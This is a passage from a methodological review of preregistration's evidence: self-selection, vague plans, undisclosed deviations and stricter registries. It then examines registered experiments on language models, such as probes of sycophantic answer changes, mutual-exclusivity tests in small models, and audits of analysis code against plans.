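| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary | Registered hypotheses, or nearly all results if unregistered | 69% | 68% |

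The way van den Akker and colleagues counted results may have hidden a difference between registered and unregistered papers. In the registered papers they counted one result for each registered hypothesis. In the others they counted almost everything in the results section, because it was too hard to tell which results tested a hypothesis. If an unregistered paper's main hypothesis succeeds 90% of the time and its four minor results 60% of the time, the average is 66%. Van den Akker and colleagues' 99% confidence interval also allows a rate as low as 55% in the registered studies.

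The registered studies were also larger, with a median sample of 216 compared with 116 for the others. For a true correlation of 0.2, the larger sample raises power from 58% to 84%, so the registered studies should have had more positive results if researchers in both groups were honest. Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size and still found no difference in the share of positive results, though they call this a crude check. Larger samples are a benefit in themselves. The registered studies were also more likely to report a power analysis (55% compared with 23%).

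*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison covering 2,006 sports science articles published in 2024, did find a difference. Among those with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the 134 registered studies and 57% of the 1,072 others. The share of hypotheses with no support was 28% with registration and 15% without. This difference looks modest. Bennett and colleagues call the effect negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, was only 0.07, but V shrinks when one group is much smaller than the other, and in planning their sample they had treated a difference of about ten percentage points as practically meaningful.

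### What the plans leave open

These differences may be so modest because most plans don't settle very much. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 105 plans on 29 choices that a psychologist could exploit. A score of 0 meant that the plan did not restrict the choice, 2 that it fixed the choice completely, and 3 that it also explicitly ruled out any alternative. About half the plans used a nearly blank form, and their median score was 0.57. The rest used a structured form with 26 questions, and their median score was 0.81.

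| Choice | Not restricted at all: blank form | Structured form | Fixed completely: blank form | Structured form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 85% | 58% | 9% | 23% |
| Missing data | 81% | 29% | 0% | 6% |
| Whom to include or exclude | 45% | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| Statistical model | 38% | 2% | 23% | 33% |
| Criteria for drawing a conclusion | 85% | 2% | 2% | 10% |

More people wrote something about each of these choices when they used the structured form, but usually not enough to settle the choice in advance, and more than half of the form's users still wrote nothing about outliers. Even the hypotheses were often unclear. Two coders reading the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

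Researchers chose their own form, and those who used the structured one were entering a competition with $1,000 prizes, whose organisers checked that every question had an answer. The form may therefore be only partly responsible for the better plans. Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, makes this objection to a later and larger study, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* by van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024). That study rated 300 plans and found that those written on longer templates were usually more complete. But about 85% of the plans from the OSF registry had come through the same competition, and none of those from AsPredicted had.

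Simonsohn, who helped to design AsPredicted, also thinks such ratings are too harsh. The lowest-rated AsPredicted plan in the study scored the equivalent of 8 out of 100, yet it named the hypothesis, the outcome measure, both conditions, the analysis and a target of 130 participants. That rules out all four kinds of p-hacking that he and his colleagues simulated in 2011, such as dropping a condition or stopping when the result looks good. He has a point, because a plan can block the most damaging choices and leave many minor ones open. But this plan didn't mention exclusions, which are among the parts of a plan that researchers most often depart from.

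### Departures from the plan

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first papers to earn a registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. They had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans because the final version was hard to identify or because basic details, such as the statistical analysis, were missing. Of the 27 studies they could check, two followed the plan exactly and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the paper didn't fully disclose. (Maziarz, whose argument comes up below, reports that only 7% of the studies deviated, but 7% is the share that did not.)

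Many deviations are harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and disclosed it. Undisclosed changes to exclusion rules (44% of studies) and to the analysis (48%) are more worrying because either can change a result. Some researchers excluded people for reasons that weren't in the plan, while others didn't report a planned exclusion rule. Claesen and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had made these changes to get a better result.

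Undisclosed deviations were also frequent in the 300 studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. In sports science, 69% of the registered papers with a hypothesis had registered a different hypothesis or none. Registered meta-analyses have no better a record, although Vaccaro uses them as a precedent for registering research that takes few resources. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* examined 100 registered meta-analyses from 2021 and found deviations in all of them, with a median of nine, eight of them undisclosed.

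These findings make it hard to interpret the matched comparison in psychology. Perhaps registration doesn't restrain flexible analysis, or perhaps it would if people wrote proper plans and kept to them. Defenders of registration could use the second explanation to dismiss any disappointing result, but it does predict that stricter registration should make a bigger difference.

### Stricter registration

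Evidence from economics fits that prediction. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. P-hacking tends to leave too many results just past the threshold for significance. They found no evidence that registration alone reduces it, and many registrations had no analysis plan detailed enough to constrain anyone. They concluded that a plan with enough detail can reduce p-hacking, in a passage quoted by Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*

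Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, is a useful test case because if those powers don't exist, every hypothesis is false and honest tests should succeed only about 5% of the time. A registry at the University of Edinburgh reviews each plan for a confirmatory study and sends nearly all back for revision. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found support for 16 of 100 hypotheses registered there, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) in unregistered studies from the same journals.

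That is a large gap, but restraining the analysis doesn't explain all of it. The registered group includes results that researchers posted to the registry and may never have published, while every unregistered result had been accepted by a journal. Watt also helped to launch the registry, and she and Wiseman coded the studies themselves. If nobody has psychic powers, 16% is still three times the rate expected by chance. A plan can't prevent every fault in an experiment, such as clues that let participants guess the answer. Some registered studies never returned results, and those may have been failures.

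Registered studies don't always find smaller effects than unregistered ones, even in parapsychology. *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli* is a meta-analysis of whether people's bodies react to events before they happen. It estimated the effect at 0.31 in 14 registered studies and 0.24 in 22 unregistered ones, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. If the effect isn't real, registration evidently did not remove whatever produced the positive results.

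### Who chooses to register

In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers chose whether to register. Suppose careful researchers get positive results in 50% of their studies and careless ones in 80%, whether or not they register. If careful researchers run 80% of the registered studies and 30% of the unregistered ones, the rates of positive results will be 56% and 71%. This 15-point gap is the same size as Schäfer and Schwarz's, even though registration has no effect in this example.

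The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because researchers may register mainly when a pilot has made them confident. That would raise the success rate of registered studies and hide a real benefit of registration. Matching papers by topic, as van den Akker and colleagues did, removes neither problem. The confound also remains when nearly everyone registers something. In a survey of experimental economists reported in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025), 86% had registered at least one study, but they could still choose which ones.

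Requiring everyone to register avoids the problem of self-selection. Wiseman and Watt describe a study of treatments for cardiovascular disease in which effects became smaller once researchers had to register their trials. Self-selection can't easily explain that, although other changes in how researchers ran trials might. The rest of the evidence from medicine is mixed. Unregistered trials showed larger effects than registered ones in an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which pool medical evidence, and in an analysis of orthodontics, but another comparison found no difference. Researchers also don't always follow the plans they register. In about a third of registered trials, the published main outcome doesn't match the registered one.

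### Searching before registering

Maziarz argues that pre-registration would not solve the replication crisis even if plans settled every choice and researchers followed them exactly. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small choices between equally defensible designs. Researchers who know their field can therefore guess which design will give a publishable result and register that one. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". For example, some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth. A company testing one of them can register a comparison with a sugar pill and follow that plan exactly. It will probably get a larger effect than if it used a placebo that also dries the mouth, because fewer patients in the comparison group will believe they got the drug.

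The argument is mainly about whole fields. If 20 teams each register a different version of an experiment, hoping to find something new, the literature will be full of contradictions even if every paper is honest.

Maziarz concedes that p-values are accurate under an ideal plan, and the best reply starts there. If no version of the experiment has a real effect, 20 registered studies will produce one false positive on average. With the flexible analysis that Simmons and colleagues simulated in 2011, where the false-positive rate passed 60%, 20 studies would produce at least 12 on average. A public registry also lets readers find the other 19 studies. If the effect varies between versions, the contradictory results are all correct, and the plans help researchers work out which choice makes the difference. A company that registers a sugar pill as the comparison has measured the drug's advantage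 over a sugar pill, and the result misleads people only if they take it to mean more than that.

This reply seems right about false positives, but it doesn't address Maziarz's point about incentives, since registration doesn't reward a team for repeating someone else's design. It is therefore quite plausible that registration won't solve the replication crisis, but this is a much weaker claim than that registration doesn't help.

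### What carries over to experiments on models

The findings about vague plans and undisclosed deviations probably also apply to experiments on AI cognition, because people write the plans in both fields. A detailed template like Vaccaro's should get researchers to mention more of their choices, but Bakker and colleagues' scores suggest that many will still describe an exclusion rule too loosely for anyone else to apply. Having a reviewer send vague plans back, as the Edinburgh registry does, may help more than adding questions to a form.

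Researchers who study models can also register the program that sends the prompts, drops the unusable replies, scores the rest and runs the test, which is rarely possible in research on people. The exclusion rule then has to be precise, because a program can't run a vague one, and anyone can find a deviation by comparing the registered program with the one that produced the results. Researchers will still have to make some unplanned changes, for example when a company withdraws a model, but they don't have to recruit extra participants.

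The percentages themselves, 44% in registered reports and 69% in ordinary registered studies, don't apply to experiments on models because they depend on how many of psychologists' hypotheses are true, how large their samples are and what their journals accept. The benefit of larger samples is also different for models, because another thousand replies are easy to collect, while different questions and different models are scarce.

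The reply to Maziarz is also weaker for experiments on models, because it assumes that the registered study will produce new data. If researchers register a prompt and then run it on the same model and questions as in the pilot, they will mostly get the same results again. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose waiting for the next model, which would avoid this problem.

But experiments with AI agents could help with the confound. Researchers could give hundreds of coding agents the same data, randomly require half of them to register a plan first, and compare how often each half reports an effect that isn't there. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, 1,000 analyses would cost $1,680. The result would apply to agents but not necessarily to people, whose careers depend on what they find.

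## What registered experiments on models have shown

No study appears to have compared registered with unregistered experiments on models. Vaccaro cites early evidence that registration is working, but that evidence comes from research on people. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), Thomas, Gligorić and Shah measured how often false results carry over to the next model. But they produced the false results themselves, on two tasks with known answers, so their figures can't show whether published experiments are more reliable when they are registered.

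Registered and unregistered experiments are hard to compare fairly, because an unregistered paper usually leaves no record of the predictions that failed. Registered experiments are also still rare. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), registering an evaluation plan is only "beginning to appear" in machine learning. For now the evidence consists of individual cases, which can show what registration reveals and how it goes wrong, but not how often. Researchers who disclose the most tend to look the worst, but since most psychologists depart from their plans, a paper with a long list of deviations may well be more trustworthy than one with none.

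### Earlier efforts in machine learning

Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tried registration in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers accepted papers before the experiments took place, as in the registered reports that van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021). Nobody seems to have published an account of how the accepted plans turned out. Because acceptance didn't depend on results, these papers could have given a good estimate of how often hypotheses in machine learning fail.

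*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-part template intended to work without the need to find reviewers. Before training a model, researchers write down what they want to predict, which data they will use and how they will measure success. After choosing a model, but before testing it on new data, they record its details, any changes to the original plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

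The way a researcher poses a prediction problem can greatly affect the result. Hofman and colleagues use the example of predicting how widely a social-media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because so few posts do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variance. A researcher who tried both could publish whichever result suited their argument.

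Hofman and colleagues studied how people would use the template by giving it to six PhD students in individual 90-minute sessions. Each student filled in the template, built a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, and then gave an interview. Several students needed reminders to commit to one option. One had registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the mean, and kept to it even after deciding that the most common value would be better. Asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected, three of the six described changing the model and going back to the test data. That makes the final score too optimistic unless the researcher reports it.

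Five of the six students saw benefits in the template. But the study can't show that the template makes published scores more accurate, because it observed only six students from one university, had no comparison group, and relied on the template's designers as observers. Half of the students missed the reason for using test data only once, even after filling in a form designed to protect that data, and this is probably the more useful finding.

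### Predictions that failed

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied what happens to a model's answers and its apparent confidence when a user pushes back. Before generating any replies, Tran registered two hypotheses about conversations in which the user argues for a wrong answer:

- A probe trained on the model's activations would predict whether its second answer was right better than the model's stated confidence did.
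- Stated confidence would rise after the user's argument, but the probe's estimate would not.

Stated confidence fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it met neither of the registered criteria. Tran reported both failures. The plan also specified that the project would continue if no hypothesis survived. This placed very little constraint on the work, but Tran labeled the rest of it exploratory, apart from two studies registered later.

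The exploratory work produced the paper's main finding. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of 200 trivia questions wrong. It corrected none of them when the user asked again, but corrected 65 when the user said the answer was wrong and supplied the right one.

Another exploratory finding was that the probe's estimate rose on wrong answers that the model kept, in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, which suggested that the probe tracked whether the model kept its answer rather than whether the answer was correct. But Tran had trained the probe on the same questions. When Tran retrained it and tested it on new questions, the pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for the other four models.

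The two later registered studies tested the claim that a model's persistent errors survive any message that doesn't contain an answer, such as asking again or starting a new chat. The claim would fail for a model if any such message repaired at least 15% of its errors. None did under the registered scoring, although one message fell a single repair short, with 9 out of 61 (14.8%). Tran attributes most of those repairs to a fault that made Llama keep writing past the end of its answers. The second of the two studies fixed the fault, and its highest rate was 6 out of 61.

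The choice of scoring method could have changed the result. Tran mainly scored replies with a simple program that looked for the right answer. A judge model, combined with a closer reading of the replies on which it disagreed with the program, put one of Llama's rates at 24 out of 160, or exactly 15%, which would have counted as a failure. The program's result stood because the judge had fallen short of its registered validation threshold. Nine of the 24 supposed repairs were also answers that the alternative scoring had already counted as right. Even so, a sample rate below 15% doesn't rule out a true rate of 15%. When Tran later collected more errors, the 95% confidence interval for an "I don't know" message from the user still extended to 15.9% for Llama and 16.3% for Qwen2.5-32B.

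*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a study of how models represent quantities, reports null results for five registered hypotheses in as much detail as its one positive result. Had the study not been registered, readers might have seen only the positive result. With the registered prompts, the model scored 50% and preferred the option in one position, so the researchers added labels to the two options and kept the content the same. This looks like a reasonable fix for a task on which the model was guessing, but readers would not have had to judge it if the researchers had registered an if-then rule for this case.

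### Predictions that mostly held

Young children tend to assume that each object has only one name, a bias called mutual exclusivity. If they see a dog and an unfamiliar object and hear "look at the dax!", they take "dax" to mean the unfamiliar object. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, tested whether small language models learn this bias from transcripts of adults talking to children. One test used sentences such as "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a". If a model has learned the bias, "that is a ball" should make "ball" less likely as the next word, because the ball has already been named.

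In a pilot with one model of this kind, the middle sentence had the opposite effect for all six pairs of nouns. Cacioli then registered four hypotheses and trained 45 new models, five for each of nine combinations of model size and training time.

| Prediction for all nine combinations | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming a noun makes it more likely to come next in over half the tests | Held, in 85% to 100% of tests |
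| With invented words, apparent exclusivity is at least as strong when the prompt contains no familiar noun | Held in all nine |
| In over half the tests, each further repetition strengthens the effect | Held in eight; 12 of 25 tests in the ninth |
| No combination shows mutual exclusivity | Held |

The fourth prediction follows from the first, so it adds nothing. Cacioli describes the third as partly confirmed, but the registered criterion required all nine combinations, so it strictly failed by a single test. Cacioli suggests that the best models had learned that parents eventually change the subject, which is plausible but a new hypothesis.

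The second prediction would have failed if even one of the 45 models had gone against it, because there were five models per combination and the registered test could reach significance only if all five agreed. The prediction also helped rule out mistaking another effect for mutual exclusivity. The models sometimes preferred an invented word to a familiar one, as mutual exclusivity would suggest, but they did so more often when the prompt contained no familiar object to exclude. The preference arose because the invented words made one another more likely.

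The evidence against mutual exclusivity in these models is strong, though not as strong as p-values down to 10⁻³¹ suggest. Each combination had 100 tests, but these were 20 prompts given to five very similar models. If only the 20 prompts count as independent, a success rate of 85% (17 out of 20) still gives a p-value of about 0.001. The hypotheses came from a pilot with a similar model and the same training text, so confirming them mainly shows that the pilot's result holds for more than one model.

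Cacioli trained the 45 models after registering, which gives much the same protection as waiting for a company's next release. The protection is incomplete because training them all took only about 31 hours on one graphics card, so a dishonest researcher could have done it beforehand.

### A registered measure that didn't fit

In an earlier registered study of models' self-knowledge, Cacioli tested the hypotheses with a different measure because the registered one, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, doesn't suit open-ended questions. The data supported the change, because across four models the ratio almost perfectly followed the relative spread of confidence scores for right and wrong answers, which it isn't supposed to measure.

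But Cacioli had already reported results with the ratio, and changing the measure reversed one of them. Mistral had the lowest ratio of the four models, but its confidence is the most informative under the new measure, which Cacioli uses in the version of the paper dated 15 July 2026. Cacioli discloses the reversal in a note at the start of that version.

The registered hypotheses were too vague for the change of measure to affect them. One was that efficiency varies between models, and another was that models rank differently by efficiency than by accuracy. Results on either measure support both hypotheses, even though one measure ranks Mistral last and the other ranks it first. If Cacioli had registered a prediction about which models would do better, the change of measure would have turned a success into a failure or the reverse.

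Replacing the ratio was the right decision, but the results are exploratory because Cacioli chose the new measure after seeing the data. The paper's statement that all its analyses are pre-registered is therefore overstated. It would have been more accurate to say that Cacioli registered the questions but not the measure used to answer them. One of the four models, Gemma-2, was also added after registration. Publishing the registered ratio alongside the new measure, as Bronder did with kappa, would have let readers compare the two.

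### An audit of code against a plan

Researchers can try in good faith to follow a plan and still run code that departs from it. This happened in a study, registered in August 2026, that tested whether compressing a model (storing each of its weights in 8, 4 or 3 bits instead of 16) changes behaviour that might bear on its welfare. In one set of tests, Qwen3-4B had a tool for ending the conversation. In another, a simulated user rejected the model's work six times in a row, and a judge model rated how frustrated its replies were.

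The main hypothesis was that compression would change how often the model ended conversations out of aversion or refusal. The researcher also predicted that the model would switch between staying and leaving in individual scenarios more often than chance would explain, that stronger compression would have larger effects, and that repeated replies to the same scenario would vary more.

The results did not support the main hypothesis. The rate of leaving changed by 1.1 percentage points at 8 bits and 0.4 points at 4 bits, and neither change was significant. The 3-bit model failed a registered criterion because compression had made it much worse at predicting text. At 4 bits, however, 22.2% of scenarios switched, compared with an expected 9.6%, and rated frustration rose by 0.9 on a ten-point scale. The researcher called the rise in frustration suggestive because the plan listed it as a secondary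 outcome with limited statistical power.

The plan included a positive control, another model called SmolLM3, to help interpret a null result. Earlier research had found that compression weakened SmolLM3's safety training. A change in its rate of leaving would show that the method could detect such changes, but the absence of a change would mean little, because the earlier research had used a different kind of compression. After seeing the null result for Qwen, the researcher replaced this control with a new comparison that included both kinds of compression.

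At first, every version of SmolLM3 failed the gate, even the uncompressed one. The screening program had treated the model as stuck in a loop when it repeated an answer, even though the simulated user had repeated its rejection word for word. After the researcher corrected this, SmolLM3's rate of leaving rose by 6.1 points under one kind of 4-bit compression (p = 0.0004) and did not change significantly under the other. This is reasonable evidence that the method can detect a change in leaving. The researcher counts the original control hypothesis as satisfied, but never ran the registered test of it.

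The researcher then used language models to compare the registration with the analysis code and found several mismatches. The code used a classifier's labels to determine whether the model had left, but the plan called for a mechanical record. The code also included eight harmless scenarios that didn't belong in the main analysis, and it didn't remove invalid responses, although the plan required it. Correcting the code raised the share of scenarios that switched at 4 bits from 22.2% to 31.8% and the share expected by chance from 9.6% to 12.6%, but didn't change any of the main conclusions.

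The correction strengthened the predicted effect, which would normally be suspicious, but the plan determined which number was right, whichever the researcher preferred. For the invalid responses, however, the researcher changed the plan to match the code. This probably makes little difference, since no more than 2% of responses were invalid in the versions that passed the gate, but the original rule was easy to apply and the researcher could have reported the results under both rules.

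### What readers can check

A study can be called "pre-registered" even if outsiders can't verify when its plans were fixed. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) uses the term for dated design documents released with the paper, not for an entry in a public registry. The paper defines the term clearly, but someone who read only a summary could easily assume there was a registry entry. Tran's plans are in the paper's supplement, but the timestamped record of when Tran fixed them is available only on request. In the study of compressed models, the researcher saved the threshold for a later check in the same update as the results, and acknowledges that nobody can verify which came first.

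Readers also need to know which results the researchers had seen before they wrote their plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* includes a third study, planned after the results of the first two were known. The plan is, in its own words, "not blind to the direction of the pattern it tests". Its prediction can still fail, but a success is less surprising than if the researchers had made the prediction without seeing those results.

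Researchers can check their code against the plan by running it on artificial data with a known answer before they open the real data. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how models represent information, the code passed four of six such checks. One estimate missed the known value by up to 0.057, when the tolerance was 0.02, an error that a line-by-line comparison of the plan and the code might have missed. Automatic checks can also contain errors. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which tested how small models repair their own programs, a registered check of the results reported a failure in a follow-up experiment because its code searched only one of the places that held the records it needed. The researchers diagnosed the error before changing any code and published the failed check.

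Language models can do some of this checking, and *RegCheck* (2026) offers a tool for comparing registrations with papers. But the models are not yet reliable enough to replace a human reader. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a study in which the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. It also cites a study in which models caught nearly all the errors that researchers had planted in statistical scripts but flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If one script in ten had an error, between 60% and 82% of the warnings would be false alarms.

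Readers can check a study against its registration much more easily when the paper lists every registered test. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures what models leave out of medical advice, has a table of each registered test, the test as the researchers ran it, and any difference between the two. The table shows that 540 of the 785 scores from one form of evaluation came from a pilot, although the plan excluded pilot data from the main analysis. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2's empty replies an omission score of 4, when the plan was to exclude them. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models left out significantly more than the threshold, but GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). The new rule is defensible, because an empty reply does omit the advice, but the result for GPT-5.2 depends on how the researchers analysed its replies.

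Whether each analysis was registered matters more than whether the paper as a whole counts as registered. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examines methods for checking whether benchmarks are valid. After registering, the researchers found two faults in their method and labelled all later analyses exploratory. They also dropped a planned check by human readers and withdrew the claims that depended on it. They gave their measure a more modest name, as the registration required if the check was dropped.
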